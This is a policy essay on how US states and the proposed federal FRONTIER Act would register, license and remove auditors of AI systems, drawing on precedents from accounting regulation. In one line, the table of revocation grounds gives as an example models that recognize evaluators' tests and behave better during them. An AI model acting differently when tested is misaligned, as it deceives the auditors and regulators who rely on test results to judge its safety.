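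The enacted bill, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to assess whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider what risks AI poses in Virginia, whether those risks can be measured, and what the framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by November 1, 2026, and no published copy was known in early December.

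Hayes has promised AI regulation in the 2027 session, but licensing for auditors may have to wait. The topics he named were chatbots, children's online safety and privacy. The commission's October meeting also focused on chatbots, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*.

### The four schemes compared

| | California register (AB 1405) | California IVO status (SB 813) | Illinois audits (SB 315) | Virginia draft license (HB 797, not enacted) |
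|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | None beyond filing information and paying a fee | The agency judges expertise and independence | None by the state; the developer must pick a competent, independent auditor | The state judges the firm's plan and its independence from the AI industry |
| Main duties | Avoid conflicts, disclose the audit's limits, keep records for ten years | Report each year on methods and funding | Follow auditing standards, explain deviations, disclose conflicts | Follow the approved plan, monitor verified systems, report each year |
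| Who can complain | Anybody, through a state website | No separate channel; the register's applies to IVOs that register | No channel for complaints about auditors | No channel in the draft |
| Grounds for removal | Any violation of the act | Several, including doubts about competence | The state has no list or license to remove an auditor from | Five, including harm from a verified system |
| Penalty on the auditor | Removal and referral to the Attorney General | Loss of the status | None in the act | Loss of the license |

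California's register is the only one of the four that will make it illegal for a removed auditor to keep selling audits. But it has the weakest entry test of the three state approvals and covers few evaluators. To protect itself properly, a state would combine California's ban with Illinois's audit requirement, so that companies had to buy audits and could buy them only from firms the state could remove from its register.

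### Cost, entry and false reassurance

California's registration fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but in a small field even that could be a burden. If the register cost $600,000 a year, a hypothetical figure, 300 registered firms would pay an average of $2,000 each. With only 40 firms, the average would be $15,000, a noticeable expense for a four-person laboratory but not for a large accounting firm. The agency could set fees according to revenue. Illinois charges its administrative costs to the large developers, which can easily afford them, and California could have done the same.

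Complying with the rules will probably cost more than the fee, because keeping good records takes staff time. But a careful buyer would demand most of those records anyway, so a proper audit would involve much of this cost even without the rules.

Any entry test also keeps some firms out, and licensing has tended to raise prices in other occupations. A strict test could do real damage because AI auditing is a young field. Virginia's draft didn't define independence from the AI industry, and a strict reading could have excluded firms that earn most of their income from AI developers, probably including many of the most experienced auditors. California's register avoids this problem by admitting almost everyone.

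The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that state designation under SB 813 is premature because audit methods are still developing. It also calls the requirements for applicants too weak, since they don't include minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. It would prefer that California rely on international standards and accreditation.

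California can enforce rules of conduct for AI auditors now and add a stricter test of skill later. The alliance is right that a state can't test competence well until experts agree on what competence looks like, but that argument is much weaker against rules of conduct. A state doesn't need a mature science of AI testing to know that a firm shouldn't audit its own work, hide its conflicts of interest or throw away its records. OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive.

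Buyers may also mistake registration for approval. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported AB 1405, told the Senate committee that the register would help companies that had never bought an audit find qualified auditors, but the state doesn't check auditors' qualifications before listing them. The agency's website must say that registration isn't an endorsement. Auditors must include their state-issued number in every advertisement, but the law doesn't require the notice to appear next to it. A company that sees only the advertisement could easily take the number as a sign of quality.

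The agency could reduce the confusion by requiring words such as "registered, not endorsed" beside the number. It could also publish removals and proven complaints, which the law doesn't require. Buyers would then have a reason to check the register, where they would see the notice.

The concern is different for IVOs. SB 813 disclaims state endorsement of any AI system or model, but not of the auditor. It could hardly do so, since designation means the state has found the auditor to be expert. Buyers will be right to read the designation as approval, so the agency should award it sparingly and withdraw it quickly.

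### The free-speech objection

An evaluator sells information, so requiring the state's permission to sell it looks like licensing speech. Two Supreme Court decisions have strengthened this objection.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law on pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed ones had to announce that they had no license. A lower court had upheld the first notice on the theory that "professional speech" gets less protection. The Supreme Court refused to recognize that category, partly because a state could then weaken the protection of almost any speech by requiring a license for it. Under the decision, states may still require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services, and they may regulate professional conduct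 even if this incidentally affects speech.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to talk therapy. The Supreme Court held that the law discriminated against her viewpoint and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly. Colorado couldn't avoid that review by classing the conversations as medical treatment. In a concurrence, Justice Kagan suggested that a law restricting what counselors discuss without taking sides would be a harder case.

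None of the four state schemes favors particular audit conclusions, so *Chiles* doesn't directly rule them out. It is unclear whether a court would treat an audit as speech or as conduct, like performing a service for a client. California can argue that it regulates the service of inspecting a company's controls and that the report is a by-product. States have long required a license to sign an audit of a company's accounts, even though that audit also produces a written opinion.

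Mapmaking cases offer the closest comparison, because a map, like a test report, consists of facts that a client has paid for. In *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit revived a free-speech claim by a company that turned legal descriptions of land into maps without a surveyor's license. In *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024), the Fourth Circuit upheld a North Carolina rule requiring a surveyor's license for certain maps made with drones, treating the rule as a regulation of professional conduct and applying a moderately demanding review. The Fourth Circuit also covers Virginia, so its approach would help Virginia defend a licensing requirement, unless *Chiles* has undermined it. An evaluator would still have a stronger claim than a mapmaker, because everyone who uses a popular chatbot has an interest in whether it gives dangerous advice, while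 the position of a client's fence is a private matter.

*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) suggests a limit on what a state should regulate. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing stock newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the federal law on advisers didn't cover impersonal advice offered to the general public. Three justices would have gone further and held that barring him from publishing violated the First Amendment. By the same reasoning, a state may remove Harbor from the list of firms that can sell compliance audits, but it probably can't stop Harbor's founder from testing a public chatbot and posting the results.

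California's law mostly respects this line, but its wording is loose. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, yet the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, the ban could cover a watchdog group that obtained leaked documents and published an analysis of whether a developer was following its own safety framework, since the group would be assessing internal controls that state law requires. A court would probably read the ban more narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem. The agency shouldn't rely on that, because the threat of a lawsuit might silence a small group before any court ruled. A regulation limiting the ban to people who audit for a client would solve the problem.

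A license is riskier than a register because it lets officials refuse applicants. When people need permission to speak, the Supreme Court has long required definite standards, so that officials can't refuse speakers they dislike. Virginia's draft provided that the agency "may, but is not required to" issue a license, even to an applicant that met every condition. The license was voluntary, so a firm without one could still have tested AI and published its findings. If it had been compulsory, the agency's discretion would have been hard to defend.

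The disclosure duties are safer. A registration number and a statement of an audit's limitations are factual information about the auditor's own service, which *NIFLA* allows states to require. But the Court struck down the notice for unlicensed centers as too burdensome, because it had to appear in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. A short registration number and the words "registered, not endorsed" are much less burdensome.

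A state would be most likely to break the rule against taking sides when removing an auditor from the register. If an evaluator embarrassed the state by reporting that a government chatbot was unsafe, and was then removed for "incompetence", it could argue that officials had punished its opinion. The agency could best protect itself by basing each removal on evidence about method, such as missing logs, undisclosed payments or contaminated questions, and by applying the same tests to auditors whose findings it welcomed.

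## The proposed federal license for AI verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would create a federal license similar to the one Virginia abandoned. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the largest AI developers would have to hire one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It hasn't become law, but it is the most detailed US plan for a license that an AI auditor could lose.

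### The July bill and its revision

The July text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since been rewriting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision, as described in a summary she released on November 19, would let stronger state rules on AI developers stand, whereas the July text would override them. No full text of the revision had appeared by November 29, so the July bill remains the best guide to the license, though the license's terms could still change.

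According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, but President Trump, who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, could veto a bill.

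### Two kinds of outside check

The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" developer is one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

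| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | A licensed IVO |
| Main question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
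| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Records | The developer may restrict the auditor's notes and copies | The IVO keeps its supporting materials for five years |
| Sanction on the reviewer | None in the bill | Loss of the license |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one Illinois will require, and neither audit needs a licensed auditor. A firm that had just lost its IVO license could keep selling compliance audits, even to the developer whose safeguards it had misjudged. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that bars such firms from both verification and compliance audits.

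The bill would give federal officials strong powers to gather evidence about independent verification organizations (IVOs). Commerce officials and the Attorney General could demand an IVO's unredacted assessment and the materials behind it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the IVO's findings. Illinois officials have no such power to re-test under their state's audit law.

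### Getting the license

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also have to name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves the definition of "independence" to regulations. The definition matters because the IVO's customers will be AI developers. A firm that earned 90% of its income from three developers might fear losing one as a customer even if it owned no shares in any of them. The Under Secretary must also find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

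Under the bill, a model meets that standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

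Suppose a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected yearly harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected yearly harm is $50 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the Under Secretary would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

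### Six grounds for revocation

The bill tells the Under Secretary to write regulations under which any of six findings would compel revocation. Examples of each, for an invented IVO, might look like this:

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | It lists a biologist who never agreed to work there |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | It promised to test with expert attackers and used interns |
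| A material change compromises its independence | A developer's main investor buys the firm |
| Models it verified failed to reach acceptable mitigation | It approved safeguards that don't stop users from getting help with a weapon |
| Technology has made its methods obsolete | Models now recognize its tests and behave better during them |
| It failed to comply with its obligations under section 5 | It signed a report that it knew was false |

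The first five grounds for revocation closely follow Virginia's draft. The sixth is new, and its wording is too broad because it has no exception for minor lapses. Section 5 gives an IVO seven days to deliver certain opinions, so read literally, the sixth ground would take away a firm's license for delivering one on the eighth day. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, softens this somewhat. It requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to revoke a license, except in cases of willful misconduct or public danger. The regulations should still limit the sixth ground to serious breaches.

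The bill sets no waiting period before a firm can apply again. The Under Secretary could convene expert panels to advise on licensing and revocation, which would help in disputes about method.

### When a verified model proves unsafe

The ground about failed models is better than Virginia's because it depends on whether the safeguards were acceptable rather than whether harm occurred. An accident that sound safeguards couldn't prevent wouldn't by itself count against the IVO, and officials could act on bad safeguards before anybody got hurt. But many failures will come to light through accidents, and safeguards tend to look worse after an accident.

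An IVO can keep its license if it shows that it identified the relevant failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections. It must also show that the failure happened because the developer did not make those corrections, and that the IVO's own work was not deficient.

Two imaginary IVOs, Pell Assurance and Stroud Review, assess rival developers. Both developers' models refuse to help with a biological weapon when asked directly, but help if the user splits the request across several conversations.

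Pell finds the weakness, reports it on March 1, and recommends monitoring that links a user's conversations. The developer replies in writing by March 15 that it will consider this for its next model. On March 22, Pell issues a signed opinion that the reply is inadequate, and by March 31 the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. When government testers get help with weapons from the model in July, Pell has dated proof that it warned the developer. It keeps its license if the monitoring it recommended would have worked. If Pell had also concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have had to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and missing that deadline could cost it the license despite the warning.

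Stroud tests only single conversations, finds nothing and reports that the safeguards are acceptable. Because it gave no warning, it loses its license. This seems right if Stroud was careless, but the result is the same if Stroud did everything in its approved plan and nobody in the field knew to look for the weakness. The Under Secretary had approved that plan as adequate, so Stroud would lose its license partly because of the government's own mistake.

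The argument for such a strict rule is that it spares officials a hard dispute about whether Stroud's methods met professional standards. It also gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems their plans didn't anticipate. But even a very good IVO would eventually miss something. Suppose an IVO assesses three developers a year, each with one serious weakness, and catches 90% of the weaknesses. If half of those it misses are later discovered, it has a 14% chance of losing its license in one year and a 54% chance within five. An IVO that catches only 60% has a 49% chance in one year and a 96% chance within five. The rule would remove the poor IVO much faster, but it would probably also remove the good one within five years.

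It could also encourage defensive reports. An IVO that listed forty possible weaknesses in every report would have a warning on file for almost any failure, and the developer would learn to ignore the list. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this tactic, since a vague warning wouldn't qualify.

A better version would treat a missed failure as strong evidence against the IVO, but let the IVO rebut it by showing that it had followed its approved plan competently and could not reasonably have discovered the weakness. The Under Secretary could still withdraw approval of the outdated method. When few IVOs exist, one that lost its license unnecessarily would also be hard to replace.

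### Penalties for a verifier that lies

Section 5(o) prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. But the civil penalties in section 5(p), up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to very large developers. A developer that lied in its response to an assessment could owe millions, while the IVO whose false assessment started the process would owe nothing under that provision. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section", which might cover an IVO, although the clause appears under a heading about developers.

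The bill's only other penalties that could apply to an IVO are for defying an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop developing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer to defy it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties could apply to an IVO that helped a developer keep a banned model running, but not to one that had only written a false report before the order.

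General criminal law fills part of the gap. Knowingly and willfully making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. IVOs would send their assessments directly to the Under Secretary, and a named official at the firm would certify each one as accurate and complete, so prosecutors would know whom to charge. They would have to prove the lie beyond a reasonable doubt, which would be feasible for invented test logs but much harder for a lenient judgment about risk.

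Losing the license is therefore the main sanction, but it would hardly deter a firm about to leave the business. Congress could extend the civil penalties to knowing misrepresentation by IVOs without changing the rest of the scheme.

### Immunity from lawsuits

Section 5(q) protects an IVO from suits over losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, as long as it was licensed when it did the assessment. Revoking the license later wouldn't remove the protection.

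The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct," a term the bill borrows from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under its narrow definition, the firm must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. A victim would need to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and couldn't obtain the IVO's internal documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss.

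The exception does not cover harm to property. If Stroud knowingly certified false results and the model then carried out a cyberattack that cost companies $3 billion but injured nobody, those companies could not sue Stroud. Yet Stroud would probably face ordinary lawsuits over an attack costing $300 million, because that falls below the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

The main argument for immunity is that an IVO could owe far more for a catastrophe than it earns. If an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of owing $20 billion, its expected annual loss equals its entire fee. Insurers might refuse to cover it, and the firms most willing to enter the market would be those with few assets to lose. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and has far more money. Honest IVOs may also report more frankly if they don't fear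 that plaintiffs' lawyers will use each caveat against them.

The case against immunity is that lawsuits don't depend on a busy agency noticing a problem. Victims have their own reasons to investigate, and courts can force a firm to hand over internal emails that no regulator thought to request. Immunity matters more in this bill because the developer picks the IVO and the IVO faces no fines. An IVO that expected to lose a valuable client by reporting a weakness would weigh that loss against the chance of losing its license.

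Immunity is defensible for honest mistakes, since liability on this scale could leave no verifiers, but it's much harder to defend for knowing lies. Congress could remove the protection whenever an IVO broke the ban on misrepresentation, whether the loss involved injury or property, and cap damages for lesser failings at an amount insurers would cover.

### State laws under the bill

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still make general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

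Illinois's audit requirement would clearly be at risk because it places a duty on developers. The state could argue that "new" refers only to laws passed after the federal one, but a court might read the word to mean any duty beyond the federal ones. California's audits of companion chatbots would probably survive because they protect children.

California's register of AI auditors would probably survive too, because it places duties on auditors and the July clause covers only duties on developers. A harder problem would arise if California removed a firm that still held a federal license. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't use its rules on practicing law to stop a man who wasn't a lawyer from preparing patent applications, because the federal patent office had authorized him. By the same logic, California could probably stop the firm from selling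 audits of compliance with state law, but not from doing the assessments required by the federal act.

Trahan's revision would instead set a floor, overriding state laws only where they protect the public less than the federal law. This could let states fill the gap in the compliance audit, for example by requiring auditors to come from a register from which they can be removed. Courts would still have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois covers some developers that the federal bill misses, such as one with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years, but the federal bill requires more of the very largest developers. A court could reasonably keep both requirements, though this would duplicate some audits.

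Preemption of state law has been the most contested part of the proposal. A June draft by the same sponsors would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. At a December debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called for a "harmonized national approach" and warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

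### Supporters and critics

Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model, called the July bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of advanced AI. It likes that IVOs would compete, improve their methods and be accountable for "real-world outcomes." Given the immunity and the lack of fines, the license would be almost the only way to hold them accountable for those outcomes.

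Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early. In the example above, Pell's warning protects its license, but the bill has no penalty for a developer that files the required reply and then ignores the advice. The government can force a change only when a catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI has said it prefers a federal requirement, which fits the July bill's single national rule better than the November floor, but that preference is not an endorsement of this license. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders also signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including outside safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire such auditors by December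 31, so many of them may choose a firm long before any license exists.

Critics mostly want the bill to go further. The advocacy group ARI summarizes its view in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill partly addresses the concern about records by requiring IVOs to keep the materials behind each assessment, but those may show little about how a developer reached its decisions between assessments. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer, including those below the bill's spending thresholds.

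### Government evaluators instead

A rival approach would have the government do the testing itself. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use or release. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the draft, models would have to meet government safety standards and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Another bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

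Government evaluators would remove the conflict of interest that the FRONTIER Act's license is meant to control. A developer couldn't choose a lenient official or threaten to take its business elsewhere. Officials with security clearances could also test models for weapons knowledge that the government wouldn't share with a private firm.

It's hard for a government to exclude an unreliable evaluator when the evaluator is its own agency. Managers can discipline or replace an individual official, but if the agency's methods are poor, the government can't revoke its license or switch to a competitor. The agency may also be slow to admit that a model it approved was unsafe. Under political pressure, officials could treat a favored company gently or an unpopular one harshly. The government would struggle to match what AI companies pay specialists, and the specialists it does hire might hope to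 work for those companies later.

Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. The July FRONTIER text would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers a year after the first suitable license to hire an IVO, so the first assessment might also come about 18 months after enactment.

Private independent verification organizations (IVOs) and government testing would work better together. The IVOs could do the regular assessments, while a small government team re-tested a few models each year without telling the IVOs which ones. The team wouldn't need to match the industry's capacity, and its results would give the Under Secretary evidence about an IVO's reliability before an accident happened.

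## What barring auditors has done in other fields

US regulators have barred accountants for decades, and researchers have measured whether audits improve when a regulator starts checking the people who do them.

### Who can bar an auditor, and on what grounds

US accountants largely regulated themselves until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the scandals at Enron and Arthur Andersen. A firm must now register with the board before it audits a public company. The board can reject an applicant, whereas California's law states no ground on which its registrar can do so.

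The board's staff inspect any firm with 100 or more public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) explains. They check a sample of each firm's audits for opinions that the firm signed without enough evidence. The board can fine a firm that breaks its rules, bar individual accountants or revoke the firm's registration. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

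The SEC can also bar accountants itself if they lack the necessary qualifications or integrity, willfully break securities law or engage in improper professional conduct. Improper conduct includes some carelessness, such as a single highly unreasonable mistake when the accountant should have known to take extra care, or repeated unreasonable mistakes that suggest incompetence. Aldgate Labs, the fictional evaluator that used contaminated questions in good faith, would be easier to exclude under a rule like this than under federal debarment. But the regulator would have to show that Aldgate had violated a professional standard, and AI testing has few of those.

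Bank regulators have a similar power over the auditors of larger banks, even though each bank hires its own. Under a joint rule from 2003, any federal banking agency can remove, suspend or debar an accountant or a whole firm for good cause, a power Illinois does not have over AI auditors. The grounds closely follow the SEC's, and also include giving a regulator false information. Accountants can have a formal hearing, but the agency can suspend them first if a bank or its depositors need protection. An SEC bar or the loss of PCAOB registration also automatically ends a firm's bank audits.

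The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) excludes test laboratories because of who owns them. Many electronic devices must be tested by an FCC-recognized laboratory before they can be sold in the United States. In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule against recognizing any laboratory that is at least 10% owned by a company or government the FCC considers a security threat. That September it began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The FCC doesn't have to show that a laboratory's results were wrong, so the case is easy to prove, but the rule can exclude an accurate laboratory and doesn't stop a dishonest one with acceptable owners. A similar rule for AI might bar any evaluator that is at least 10% owned by an AI developer.

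The Defense Department's certification program for suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), leaves most decisions about who may assess suppliers to a private accreditation body called the Cyber AB. The Cyber AB authorizes assessment firms and can suspend them or withdraw their status for breaking the program's rules. Defense Department staff check each firm's own cybersecurity before it can start assessing suppliers, and nobody may assess a supplier they helped to prepare within the previous three years. The department can also send its own assessors to a supplier whose certificate looks doubtful, and their result overrides the private firm's.

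### BF Borgers

In May 2024 the SEC barred BF Borgers, an audit firm near Denver, for faking its work on a very large scale. According to SEC (2024), the owner, Benjamin Borgers, had staff copy the working papers from earlier audits, change the dates and pass them off as new. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place and second-reviewer approvals that nobody had given. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* adds that one employee signed off as the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds.

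The SEC's case against the audit firm BF Borgers covered 369 clients and more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of the clients' filings relied on audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, agreed to pay $2 million. Both accepted permanent bans from practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

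The firm had been growing for 15 years. Foley reported in the *Financial Times* that it had the eighth-largest client list of any US audit firm but only 50 staff, 10 of them certified public accountants. Regulators had been finding problems there for at least seven years. The dates below come mainly from Hamilton & Associates Law Group. The 2021 results come from PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), and the length of the 2022 bar comes from Brasseur (2022).

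| Date | What regulators found or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | PCAOB inspectors find serious deficiencies in all 7 audits they check |
| 2018 | Colorado fines the firm $3,000 and Borgers $1,000 for using an accountant with no Colorado license |
| 2019 | Inspectors find serious deficiencies in 8 of 9 audits; the PCAOB suspends one accountant for a year over earlier work at the firm |
| 2021 | Inspectors find serious deficiencies in 10 of 10 audits; the firm has 168 public-company clients, up from 80 in 2019 |
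| May 2022 | The PCAOB bars a former director of the firm for at least two years |
| 2022 | Inspectors find serious deficiencies in 11 of 11 audits |
| December 2023 | Canada's audit regulator bans the firm from taking new clients |
| March 2024 | Colorado fines Borgers $5,000 over audits of retirement plans |
| May 2024 | The SEC bars the firm and its owner permanently |

The inspectors had plenty of evidence against Borgers, which had failed 25 of 26 checks by then. Across all the firms inspected in 2021, about 34% of audits had serious deficiencies, according to PCAOB staff. At that rate, a firm would fail ten checks out of ten about once in 48,000 tries, though the real chance was higher because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. One Borgers partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which left less than two working days for each. Reviewers shared a single login that partners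 could also use, so the files didn't show who had reviewed them.

The inspectors' published findings describe inadequate work, and the SEC needed its own investigation to establish the fraud. But a firm with that record should have lost its registration for incompetence alone. The PCAOB uses inspections largely to get firms to improve, and by law it must keep criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months while the firm tries to fix them. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* notes that inspection reports and disciplinary orders often come out late as well. The board punished two of BF Borgers's accountants for audits from 2014 to 2018, while the firm went on doubling its client list.

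The bad reports evidently didn't put clients off, and some may have liked what they read. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a law professor's study of AI auditors, notes that it can be rational for an auditor to market itself as accommodating to managers. Canada's ban on new clients seems a good early response to a firm like this, because it stops the firm's growth without sending every existing client to look for another auditor at once.

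The SEC's ban on Borgers left more than 170 public companies needing an auditor. The agency gave some of them extra time to file their accounts, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Exemptive Order Providing Additional Time for Certain Registrants* (2024). Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024) counted 149 clients leaving Borgers that quarter and 47 firms taking on at least one of them, though many companies were still looking. The ban didn't withdraw the old audits, and the SEC left each company to consider whether its past filings needed correcting.

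A new auditor may find what the old one missed. According to PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies a year made a major restatement between 2005 and 2024, meaning they had to correct and reissue their accounts. Just under 30% of those companies had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies overall. Out of 1,000 companies, that means roughly 9 restatements among the 110 that changed auditor and 21 among the 890 that didn't, so the rate was more than three times as high among companies that changed. Part of the difference probably arises because companies in trouble change auditors more often.

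### Whether the worst firms leave

Regulators bar few firms, so their biggest effect may be on firms that leave before anyone examines them. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) studied the years after the 2002 law known as SOX introduced registration and inspection for auditors. More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market. Compared with small auditors that stayed, they were more likely to have avoided the profession's own peer reviews and to have broken PCAOB rules, and they got worse reports from the reviewers and inspectors who examined them. Their former clients were more likely to get a "going concern" warning, which says the company might not survive, from the next auditor. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspection improved audits by giving weak firms a reason to quit.

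This evidence is observational, and some of it has another explanation. Registration and inspection are nearly as much trouble for a firm with three public clients as for one with thirty, so a competent small firm might also decide that auditing public clients was no longer worth it.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, studied the same departures but measured quality by how often clients later had to restate their accounts, and by accruals that leave room for managers' judgment, which companies can use to make their profits look better. They did not find that the departing firms were worse on these measures than the small firms that replaced them. Both results could be right, because firms that neglected peer review and ignored the rules may have left without any improvement in the accounts that investors read.

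A rise in warnings is also ambiguous, because an auditor who fears inspection might warn too often. Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement* gives some evidence against this from a different kind of sanction. After regulators punished audit firms whose staff had cheated on exams, the firms more often reported failed internal controls at clients that later had to restate their accounts. Unpunished auditors in the same countries changed their behavior too.

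In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies that faced PCAOB inspection with those that didn't because foreign governments had refused to let inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began. On balance, this research suggests that inspection improves audits, which is also the view of Audit Analytics in *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*. There is weaker evidence that it does so by driving out bad firms rather than by making the remaining ones more careful.

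### Stricter entry rules

Raising entry requirements has a poorer record. US states raised the college coursework required for an accounting license from about 120 semester hours to 150, at different times over several decades. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), John Barrios compared accountants who qualified under the old and new rules. The longer requirement reduced the number of people entering the profession, deterring strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better on job-market measures of quality and left public accounting at similar rates.

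These measures track careers, so they can't show directly whether the audits got better. But an extra year of college is easy for a legislature to require and has little to do with the job. In 2025 Ohio and then many other states began to offer accountants a route to a license without it. A state that made AI auditors hold a particular degree would probably repeat the mistake. Asking applicants to find faults planted in a chatbot would at least test something they will have to do.

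### The Gujarat experiment

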